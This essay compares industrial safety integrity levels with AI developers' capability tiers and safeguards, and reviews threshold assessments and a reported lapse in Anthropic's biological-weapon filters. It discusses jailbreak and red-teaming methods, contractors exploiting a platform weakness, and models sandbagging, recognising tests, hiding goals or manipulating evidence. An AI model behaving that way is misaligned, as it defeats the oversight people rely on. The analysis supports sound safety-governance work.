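| Measures attached | Mostly rules for developing the function | Mostly protection against misuse and theft |
| Author of the scale | A standards committee | The developer |
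| Assessor | A person or body whose required independence depends on the level | The developer, with some outside testing |

The most important difference, shown in the first two rows, is that a SIL grades the protection, whereas a capability threshold grades the danger and leaves the developer to decide how good the protection must be. In the pressure vessel example, the hazard is the rising pressure, and the SIL belongs to the function that shuts the valve. With an AI model, the hazard is its ability to help make a weapon, and the protection is a safeguard such as a filter that blocks questions about weapons.

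Anthropic's ASLs came closest to SILs in this respect, because the number described the safeguards. Google DeepMind's levels describe only the capability. OpenAI uses "High" for both, so a model with High capability needs safeguards that meet a "High standard". This makes "High" ambiguous in a similar way to "SIL 3". A reader who learns that a model is "High" knows that it is dangerous without safeguards, but not whether it has them.

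The same model can also have several grades. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses one model separately for weapons, cyber attacks, manipulation and loss of control. A chemical plant likewise has many safety functions, each with its own SIL. But a plant's safety functions usually run on separate equipment, while a model's dangerous capabilities all come from the same weights. Stealing the weights exposes all of those capabilities at once, so the whole model has to meet the strictest security requirement that applies to any of them.

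#### How often the hazard arises

IEC 61508 derives a level from the frequency of the hazard and the tolerable rate of accidents. The AI policies use neither figure to set a tier. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon crosses the threshold whether ten people or ten thousand would try to make one. The policies are therefore closer to the 1996 defence standard, which started from the severity of the accident, or the 1994 MISRA guidelines for cars, which ignored how rarely a vehicle skids. Such schemes do not depend on an estimate of frequency, which would be very uncertain for AI.

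Developers consider frequency later, when they decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind then considers how widely it will release the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what is available elsewhere. If another company offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, releasing the new one adds less risk. OpenAI may relax its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

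The standard for safety functions has no such provision, so an engineer may not give a vessel a weaker shutdown system just because the plant next door has a worse one. The developers' reasoning is partly sound, since a determined attacker would choose the less protected model, whereas a pressure rise cannot move to another plant. But the provision makes the required protection depend on what competitors do, so a tier alone does not determine the safeguards.

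#### Targets in words

None of the three schemes attaches a failure rate to a tier. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic refer to "acceptable" levels of risk. MISRA also used words instead of numbers. Bishop's objection to IEC 61508, that it attached numbers to development methods without a technical basis, therefore does not apply to the AI policies. Without numbers, however, two people can read the same policy and disagree about whether a set of safeguards meets it.

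OpenAI expects its staff to choose a measure of effectiveness and a target score for each safeguard. For instance, a monitor might have to catch a certain share of harmful conversations. But these scores apply to particular safeguards in a particular release, and the framework does not combine them into a probability of severe harm.

The calculation used for the pressure vessel would be hard to apply even with better data, because it starts from a tolerable accident rate. If no rate is tolerable, the permitted probability of failure is zero, which no real safeguard can achieve. Feakins and colleagues raise the related problem that, if risk combines probability with severity, even a negligible chance of human extinction appears to carry infinite severity. They turn to the British principle of ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which the owner of a risk may stop reducing it once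 the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

#### Authors and assessors

AI developers write their own tiers and can change them when they like, whereas IEC 61508 is written by an international committee, and its first two editions were twelve years apart. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. Frequent revision makes sense when the models change every few months, and each of the companies describes its policy as a work in progress. But a company can also rewrite a rule that constrains it as one of its models approaches the threshold.

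The developers also decide which tier a model has reached. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee provides oversight. Outside testing depends on whether OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and whether good testers are available. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the new edition an improvement overall but objects that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, describe an industry-wide trade-off in which a developer that assigns its own tiers can act quickly, but nobody independent verifies the result. They would prefer an independent body to certify the assignments.

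OpenAI has since given outsiders a larger role. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. This brings the company closer to practice under IEC 61508, although in that standard a published table determines how independent an assessor must be, rather than an agreement with the developer.

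### Attackers, open-ended use and missing accidents

An AI filter has to stop people who want a weapon and will look for its weaknesses, whereas a shutdown system responds to physical events such as a pressure rise. If a filter lets through one in every 1,000 harmful requests, its probability of failure on demand would put it at the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. An attacker who rewords a request 1,000 times, with the same chance of success each time, has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. The real chance may be higher, because attackers learn from each refusal. Once they find a wording that works, they can reuse and share it, so a successful attack resembles a systematic failure in software, which recurs whenever the same conditions recur.

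Attackers also undermine the statistical tests that engineers use for functions that act on demand. A developer could easily send a filter the 46,000 test requests that would support a SIL 4 claim at 99% confidence. But the result would be valid only if future requests resembled those in the test, and an attacker will deliberately try requests that do not. IEC 61508 does cover foreseeable misuse, but misuse of a machine usually means a careless operator, who does not become more likely to leave a guard open because the guard has worked well so far.

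A model may perform differently in a safety test than in real use. OpenAI calls the ability and tendency to do this "sandbagging" and lists it among the capabilities it studies. To account for it, OpenAI uses tests that overcome the problem or assumes the highest capability consistent with the results. Ordinary safety equipment rarely raises this concern, because components such as relays do not detect when they are being tested.

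A second difference is that a general-purpose model has no fixed use. Ladkin argued that a Linux-based operating system could not have an integrity level of its own, because nobody had specified the safety function it would serve. The same argument applies to an AI model, which may help a student with homework in one conversation and control a company's computers in the next. Redmill's objection to the phrase "a SIL 3 pump" also applies, because the harm from a wrong answer depends on what the user does with it.

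Developers partly avoid this problem by fixing the threat in advance instead of the use. They ask whether a model could enable a novice to make a known biological weapon, or find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended computer systems, rather than how dangerous it is in general. This gives them something definite to test, but it covers only the threats that someone has thought of. A plant engineer can also miss a hazard, as the designers of some aircraft software did, but the engineer at least knows what the plant contains and what it is for. OpenAI repeats its assessment when the conditions of use change significantly, for example when it lets customers retrain a model or publishes the weights.

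Third, AI developers lack accident records. IEC 61508 expects a developer to support an assumed hazard rate with evidence such as operating experience. OpenAI's framework covers only disasters that nobody could have caused in the same way before, which rules out most of this evidence. OpenAI accepts that it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

Smaller incidents provide some information. For example, the breach at Hugging Face led OpenAI to change its research systems within weeks. But it is hard to estimate a rate of severe harm from such incidents. Short could estimate unsafe failures in railway signalling from accidents because British records gave a ratio of dangerous incidents to accidents. Nobody can calculate the corresponding ratio for AI without a record of severe accidents.

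### The case for a common standard

Feakins and colleagues still think that AI would benefit from something like integrity levels. They note that SILs usually rest on an industry standard, whereas AI tiers rest on voluntary commitments. They would like standards for the individual hazards within the tiers, and cite ISO 26262, the standard for cars, as a model. They think such standards could clarify the processes and metrics that AI developers follow. They acknowledge "long-standing reservations about SILs" only in passing, and the comparison is a small part of a paper about safety cases.

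A common standard would help most by changing who writes the scale and how models are assessed against it. Every developer would have to use the same definitions, and an outside assessor could check a model against a text the developer had not written. The grades might still be inconsistent. ISO 26262 gives every carmaker the same tables, yet practitioners who use them still disagree about which level to assign to the same hazard.

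It would not supply failure rates either. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods to work poorly on AI systems, whose behaviour is uncertain and can vary from one run to the next. One example is formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a program meets its specification. Engineers have long doubted how practical these are even for much simpler software. An AI version of integrity levels would probably have to keep the graded measures and drop the failure rates, which is close to what the developers already have.

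The larger change would be in the measures. A SIL mostly governs how engineers specify, write and check a system, while AI tiers mostly govern the safeguards around a finished model. Feakins and colleagues criticise the same emphasis in AI developers' safety cases. In their view, developers tend to argue that a model is safe because tests before release found nothing wrong. An aircraft, they write, is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". For a model, those decisions might include removing information about weapons from the training data or choosing a design whose reasoning people can follow.

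OpenAI moved in this direction after the events of August. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It describes full safety cases as a long-term aim, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

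## Does applying a tier's safeguards show that the risk is acceptable?

A developer can apply every safeguard that its policy prescribes for a tier and still not know how likely a catastrophe is. Concluding that the risk is acceptable because the safeguards are in place is much the same mistake as treating a SIL 3 development process as proof of a SIL 3 failure rate. Anthropic's tiers are a good test of whether AI developers encourage this mistake, because the company has used "ASL-3" for a kind of model and for a set of safeguards, and has also tied it to a level of risk.

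### What "ASL-3" has meant

In a footnote to the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) wrote that "ASL-N" primarily meant a set of safety measures, but was also a convenient informal name for a model that needed them. The informal use was more prominent. In the main text, Anthropic defined an ASL-3 model as one that would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe, or that showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. It used the same sense in its public announcement of the policy, writing that ASL-3 "refers to systems" with such capabilities. The label could therefore mean either that a model was dangerous or that it was well protected.

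The 2023 levels also reflected a judgement about risk. Anthropic assessed each model's risk relative to a world that had search engines and textbooks but no other advanced AI. An unchanged model could drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if, for instance, defences against biological attack improved. Anthropic ruled out lowering a model's level on the grounds that other companies' models were just as dangerous, because it feared a race to the bottom.

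When Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, it separated capabilities from safeguards and limited the term "ASL" to the safeguards. Under that definition, a model could fall under the ASL-3 standard but could not itself be an "ASL-3 model". Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still has an entry for "ASL-3 models" in its table of contents.

In the rewrite, Anthropic still described the standards as corresponding to "a particular level of risk" and intended the required safeguards to reduce risk to acceptable levels, but it quantified neither level. It also loosened its position by saying that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that its own models would then add little to the danger. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk if it did so. The safeguards required for a given capability could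 therefore have become weaker as the overall risk rose.

After the rewrite, the ASL label alone no longer showed whether a model had reached a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model the company deployed under the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the standard covered models that had reached the threshold and models that the company could not yet show were below it.

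Anthropic stopped using the levels as the basis of its policy in February 2026, and since then "ASL-3 protections" has been the name of a particular package of measures. In version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic lists conversation filters, access controls for trusted users, continual testing and security controls. In its risk reports, the company separately assesses the risk from models under these protections.

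### Methods and outcomes in the ASL-3 standard

Like the software tables in IEC 61508, the 2023 version of ASL-3 partly prescribed methods. It required Anthropic to use automated detection of misuse, for example, and to keep records of inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. But it also required a result. World-class experts had to attack the deployed system and fail to obtain information that would significantly enable a catastrophe. (Developers call such trial attacks red-teaming.)

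In 2024 Anthropic replaced many of the prescribed measures with required outcomes. Red-teaming had to show that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely" to consistently obtain information that greatly increased their ability to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic also had to show that it would find and fix any breach before an attacker got meaningful help from it. Staff set out the evidence in a Safeguards Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decided whether it was enough.

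An engineer who met these requirements would know more about the finished system than one who had only followed the IEC's tables. The security half of the standard still relied partly on effort. Anthropic expected it to require 5 to 10% of employees to work on security or related tasks, but that staffing level does not show how hard the model's weights are to steal.

The outcomes were also hard to check because Anthropic stated them in words rather than numbers. The policy sets no number of red-teaming hours and no pass mark. According to a footnote, this is because a principled pass mark would depend on how well the company monitors use and how fast it can respond to a breach. That is a good reason not to fix one number for every model, but it means that whether the outcomes have been met is a matter of judgement.

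### From safeguards to acceptable risk

Even if Anthropic's assessors all agree that a model meets the ASL-3 standard, they can't conclude that its risk is acceptable without establishing an upper limit on the risk posed by a model with these capabilities and safeguards. Someone also has to decide how much risk to accept.

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe how a developer could base a safety case on its existing policy, by arguing that a model is below every capability threshold or that the promised safeguards are in place. They consider this insufficient, because the developer must also justify the policy by explaining why following it avoids unacceptable risk.

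*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a way to supply the missing premise. It distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. A risk threshold might state that a model must not raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. The developer or a regulator would set this limit first. Analysts would then map how a model's capabilities could lead to the harm and estimate the level of capability at which the risk exceeds the limit. That level would become the capability threshold, and the analysts would choose safeguards that should keep the risk below the limit.

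#### An example with invented figures

Suppose that 100 people a year try to use a model to make a biological weapon. One in 1,000 of them would cause a catastrophe with the model's help but would fail without it. With no safeguards, the model would then cause 0.1 catastrophes a year. If society tolerates one in 10,000 years, the calculation is the same as for the pressure vessel:

maximum share of attackers who defeat the safeguards = 0.0001 per year ÷ 0.1 per year = 0.001

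To keep the risk tolerable, the safeguards must therefore fail against no more than one attacker in 1,000. If 1,000 people a year try instead of 100, the limit is one in 10,000. A developer that applied the same safeguards in both cases, with a failure rate of one in 1,000, would meet the tier's requirements each time, but in the second case the risk would be ten times the tolerable level.

The formula also assumes that skill in defeating safeguards is unrelated to skill in making weapons. If people who could make a weapon are also unusually good at getting past a filter, the formula underestimates the risk. None of these inputs is easy to estimate, but anyone who calls the remaining risk acceptable has made some assumption about them.

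#### Do current policies state a target?

Regulators in other industries set risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues cite the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. In 2024 they found that AI companies did not appear to have such clear limits.

The main policies still don't set a complete risk threshold. OpenAI's definition of severe harm and Anthropic's similar 2023 definition of a catastrophe specify how severe the harm must be, but neither company attached a maximum probability. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as the newest on 2 December 2026, recommends that developers make a "strong argument" about each danger. For known types of chemical and biological weapon, the argument should show that individuals and small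 teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm.

Anthropic now estimates the risk itself, which earlier versions of its policy did not clearly require. Each risk report must analyse the absolute risk that remains after the safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic (2026) says these reports "quantify risk", but the ratings it has announced are phrases such as "very low". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), welcomes the reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

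There are good reasons to be wary of a numerical target. Koessler and colleagues concede that estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable, and that a strict limit would give developers an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. They therefore recommend that companies continue to base decisions mainly on capability thresholds, and use risk thresholds to help set those capability thresholds. They would prefer regulators to set the risk thresholds, because regulators have the most legitimacy to do so.

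A target may also be impossible to check. Buhl and colleagues give a purely illustrative target in which the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people must stay below 10⁻⁷ per year. Counting a year as 10,000 hours, that is 10⁻¹¹ per hour, a hundredth of the lowest rate that the IEC lets anyone claim for a single system. Supporting the figure at 95% confidence by observing the model in use would take 30 million years without a catastrophe. A developer who put this figure beside "ASL-3" would repeat the mistake for which Bishop criticised the IEC.

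A target can be useful even if nobody can verify it. A developer would have to state how many attackers it expects and how often it expects the safeguards to fail. Outsiders could then dispute those numbers, which they cannot do if the developer says only that the risk is "acceptable".

### Eleven months without the filters

Even the claim that the safeguards are in place can be wrong. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that read conversations and block those that might help someone make a biological weapon. In August 2026 the company disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026) that these classifiers had not run on the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until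 April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors did the vetting and did not screen many of these people adequately.

One software setting, meant only for internal use, had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic's policy calls for layers of defence so that one catches what another misses, but these two layers shared a cause of failure, like two shutdown channels on the same power supply. The models were supposedly under ASL-3 protections throughout. In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk from its models "very low". It has since revised it to "low" and now thinks it more likely that other similar problems exist.

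Anthropic then searched every message people had sent through the platforms in this period. An AI model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and most of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is a real result with no failures, so the bound for failure-free testing applies if the search would have caught every case. At 95% confidence, fewer than 3 in 50,000 people with this access, or about one in 17,000, would misuse it. That is some evidence of how often the hazard arises, a figure the AI policies lack. The limit is still weak, because at that rate a service with 10 million users could have 600 people who would misuse it.

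The rate also should not be applied to the future, because the bound assumes that later users resemble earlier ones. The contractors had joined to do paid work, probably without knowing that the filters were off. An attacker who learned of the gap would have had a reason to apply for a job at a vendor, and Anthropic admits that such a person could probably have got one before April 2026.

Some contractors found another weakness on the same platforms and exploited it to access models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which ran without the biological filters for about two weeks while they had access. Anthropic closed the route on the day it learned of it and found no theft of model weights.

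### Testing the safeguards directly

AI developers can answer the charge of confusing methods with results better than software engineers could. Demonstrating a SIL 4 controller's failure rate may take hundreds of millions of hours of operation, whereas anyone with access to an AI model can try to defeat its filters today. If skilled people try for long enough and fail, that is evidence that the safeguards work, whatever methods the developer used to build them.

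These tests mainly look for "universal jailbreaks", techniques that defeat the safeguards for most questions in a dangerous subject. Anthropic is most concerned about those that yield detailed and accurate answers, since somebody making a weapon would need help with many steps. It looks for them through its own red-teaming and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the weaknesses they report. US and UK government testers have also examined the filters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that giving these testers the filters' internal scores helped them refine their attacks, and that sustained work uncovered more complex weaknesses than single evaluations did. A short test by people without inside knowledge is therefore likely to make the filters look stronger than they are.

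The 2023 policy contains a figure to which the testing bound can be applied. Anthropic expected ASL-3 red-teaming to take "at least many dozens of hours" in each subject. Suppose that the experts spend 60 hours and never succeed:

rate of successful attacks < 3.0 ÷ 60 hours = 0.05 per hour, at 95% confidence

The test would therefore be compatible with one success in every 20 hours of expert work. To show that a success takes at least 1,000 hours on average, the experts would need to work for 3,000 hours without succeeding. A large company could run a test that long, so this kind of testing is far more feasible here than for SIL 4 software.

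But the calculation treats an hour of attack as a fixed unit, and recent results undermine that assumption. In an October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) compared an automated red-teaming system with the bug bounties it had run against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The comparison paired each of eight bounty questions with each of three generations of classifiers. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairs and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties.

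Automated testing lets Anthropic find weaknesses sooner and repair them before outsiders find them, and Anthropic judged the automated findings more substantial overall than those from the bounties. But the best human attempts in the earlier tests had evidently not shown how much an attacker could extract. If attackers acquire similar tools, 3,000 hours of failed human attempts will be weak evidence that the safeguards can withstand 48 hours of automated ones.

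The result is also a limited measure of the classifiers. It ranks two ways of attacking them but doesn't give the share of attacks that succeed or show whether any of the answers would have helped someone make a weapon. The 24 pairs reuse the same eight questions, so they are not 24 independent trials. Anthropic both built the automated system and judged the comparison.

The classifiers also change, so a test of one generation does not necessarily apply to the next. Freezing them to keep the test results valid would be unwise, because attackers keep looking for ways round them. In its roadmap, Anthropic promises to maintain the rigour of its protections but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

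The ability to repair safeguards is also a reason not to judge them only by how often an attack succeeds. A single failure of a shutdown valve may destroy the vessel, but someone making a biological weapon might need a model's help for months. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to repairing newly discovered weaknesses promptly, for example within half the time in which a catastrophe could realistically occur. If an attack takes three months to cause harm, a repair after six weeks could still interrupt it, unless the attacker has already saved the most useful answers.

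This defence depends on Anthropic noticing the attack. A developer could test it by planting realistic attacks in ordinary traffic and recording how long its staff take to detect and stop each one. The test would have to cover every route to the model. On the contractor platforms, where logging was also off, a planted attack would have gone undetected for up to eleven months.

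## Can anyone tell whether a model has crossed a threshold?

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards without having determined whether the model needed them. The safeguards are required for models that can significantly help novices make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's announcement said that, because of Opus 4's knowledge of such weapons, the company could no longer clearly rule this ability out, as it had for every earlier model, and that a firm answer would need more study.

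In one of the tests behind the decision, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. The model evidently helped, but the test could not show whether it helped enough to cross the threshold, because a good plan may still fail in a laboratory.

Anthropic did not have to settle whether Opus 4 had crossed the first threshold, because it applied the ASL-3 safeguards early. Its policy at the time allowed it to deploy a model that was far enough below the threshold, or one that had crossed it if those safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment confirmed that the model needed nothing stronger. Anthropic still had to rule out a need for ASL-4, and it concluded that there was none. The precaution therefore moved the burden of proof to the next threshold, which works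 as long as the model is far below that threshold.

A capability is in one respect easier to check than a SIL target, which may take millions of failure-free hours to confirm. A model can demonstrate a skill in an afternoon, and one convincing success is enough to show that it has the skill. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence, because the model might have succeeded with better instructions or tools. Tests are therefore better at showing that a model has crossed a threshold than that it has not.

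In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because they could miss new risks or indicate danger too early. It instead asked for an argument that each model was far enough from every threshold. It also dropped a fixed sixfold margin between its models and a threshold, because evaluation science was too immature to show how large the margin should be.

### Twice the rate of progress

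The threshold for automated AI research is harder to check than the one for weapons. If AI models do the research that produces better models, all other dangerous capabilities could develop very quickly. Anthropic gives two ways to meet this threshold in version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026. The first is that its models can replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration", in which the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate.

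Progress has to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

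Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's illustration, a developer normally triples its computing power in a year and also triples the efficiency of its algorithms, which together give ninefold growth. Two such years give 9 × 9, so a developer that doubled its rate would achieve 81-fold growth in a single year. As a formula:

multiple of the baseline rate = ln(observed yearly growth) ÷ ln(baseline yearly growth)

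Suppose ninefold growth in a year is normal and a developer measures 27-fold growth. Since ln 27 ÷ ln 9 = 1.5, progress appears to be 1.5 times as fast as normal. But if the measurement could be three times too high or too low, true growth could be anywhere from ninefold, which is no speedup, to 81-fold, which is twice the normal rate. An error this large is plausible because a developer can count its computers but has to estimate how much computing a better algorithm saves.

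An error in the baseline matters even more. If the 27-fold figure is exact but normal growth is 5.2-fold rather than ninefold, the developer has doubled its rate, because 5.2 × 5.2 is about 27. The baseline is also partly hypothetical, because nobody can observe how fast a company that uses AI throughout its research would have progressed without it.

Measuring for longer reduces the effect of an error. The table below shows this for a constant apparent rate of 1.5 times the baseline, assuming the measured growth could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

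| Measurement period | Measured growth | Possible multiples of the baseline rate |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 5.2-fold | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| One year | 27-fold | 1 to 2 |
| Two years | 729-fold | 1.25 to 1.75 |

After two years, this developer could be confident that its rate had not doubled. But a developer whose rate had doubled would also need a long time to find out, and by then it would have built several more models under the old safeguards.

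The definition has changed too. Until February 2026 Anthropic had two research thresholds, and the lower one was for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. GovAI explains that the company then replaced both with a single threshold, for a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. Anthropic revised the wording again in April and July.

The July revision addressed a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research while something else, such as a shortage of easy discoveries, slows it down by as much. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because overall progress might continue at the same pace. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". These refinements are sensible, but an engineer checking a SIL 3 function knows what to count, while a model close to Anthropic's threshold could be above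 it under one version and below it under the next.

### Tests that models have outgrown

The first route to the threshold, replacing the research staff, sounds easier to test because a developer can compare a model's results on research tasks with people's. But by April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had exceeded top human performance on every task in the company's automated research tests, according to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the model's evaluations. On one task, making a small program run faster, its best result was a 399-fold speed-up, compared with 190-fold and 252-fold for two earlier models.

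Anthropic still judged that the model could not replace its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones, but it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. The judgement may well have been right, since research also involves choosing problems and noticing when an approach has failed. But once a model gets top marks on every task, the tests can no longer measure how far it is from the threshold.

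Outside testers had the same difficulty two months later. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly estimate an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR could not establish the limit, because the model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in its earlier evaluations. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because the model had misread subtle instructions and chosen poor measures of success to pursue, and its results were roughly in line with the existing trend. METR had also received a little more evidence from Anthropic.

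Harder tests would restore some of the lost information, but only if the models perform as well as they can. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that "evaluation awareness", a model's recognition that it is being tested, might be more common than it believed. It also said that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it thought, and that relevant abilities could change suddenly as models grew.

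These limitations affect the report's argument about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic builds the argument from eight main claims and gives most of its likelihoods in words. For example, it says its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model has a hidden misalignment that affects all its behaviour. On its own, "somewhat likely" could mean 55% or 75%, and the difference would matter to a reader comparing two models.

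Verbal probabilities are also difficult to combine. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that any of the models has a severe misalignment of this pervasive kind that nobody has noticed. It bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour. Each of these on its own supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak pieces of evidence can justify a strong conclusion if they are independent. But if models can hide their goals during tests, the assessment of the current models and the experience with earlier ones could both be misleading for the same reason.

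The difficulty grows near the research threshold. Anthropic warns in its policy that by then AI systems might do much of the research and analysis behind risk assessments, and might also be good at manipulating evidence. It recommends that developers set very high standards of evidence because of this possible manipulation. In one section of the August report, Claude reviews Anthropic's risk assessment. Such a review may catch mistakes, but it cannot provide independent evidence about whether Claude is trustworthy.

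Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in the report, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Events outside the planned tests had prompted the change. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the company should have changed its mind more often. He complained that at several points it conceded versions of his objections without changing its conclusions.

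Outside reviewers have had varying degrees of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. Review can also change what a developer publishes. After examining the research section of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public version.

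### An estimate of 1.97

In August 2026 Anthropic concluded that it had not met the research threshold. A news article carried by Webull, a trading platform, reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its main codebases. The company thought AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models.

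The private version of the report was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

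A multiple of 1.97 on the policy's ninefold baseline corresponds to about 76-fold growth in a year, and the threshold is 81-fold. A 7% error in measured growth would be enough to change the answer. Nobody can measure AI progress that precisely, so "less than a factor of 2" was misleading about the distance from the threshold.

The speed-up is only part of the definition, and its cause was also uncertain. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had produced the 2025 acceleration, but believed its models had become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models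 had not.

METR then assessed the company's progress up to October more broadly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its main estimate that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If the ninefold baseline applied, that range would mean 17-fold to 729-fold growth a year. METR thought that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the findings alongside Anthropic's policy and thought that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

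Some of the remaining uncertainty is about what METR's estimate covers. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff involved judged that progress had doubled on "well-specified tasks", but the threshold concerns AI capabilities in aggregate. A model could improve quickly at tasks with a clear score and more slowly at open-ended research. Estimates also depend on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised one estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Someone who studied only public models could reasonably have concluded that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump.

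The evidence is still hard to interpret, even with better access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible readings. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public cannot fully check METR's reasoning and has to rely on its judgement. Anthropic explained that the removed information could speed up other AI developers, which is a legitimate concern for a threshold meant to warn of dangerously fast progress.

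Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes figures that developers could publish regularly, including the share of AI research that AI performs. That share would help outsiders follow the trend, but it would not show whether the rate of progress had doubled, because according to the policy, doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double it.

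### What Anthropic declared in the autumn

Anthropic's position changed while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the prospectus with two later amendments and with the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2.

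| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | This had already happened in the past, and the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
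| 10 November | Second amendment | The company had met the threshold |

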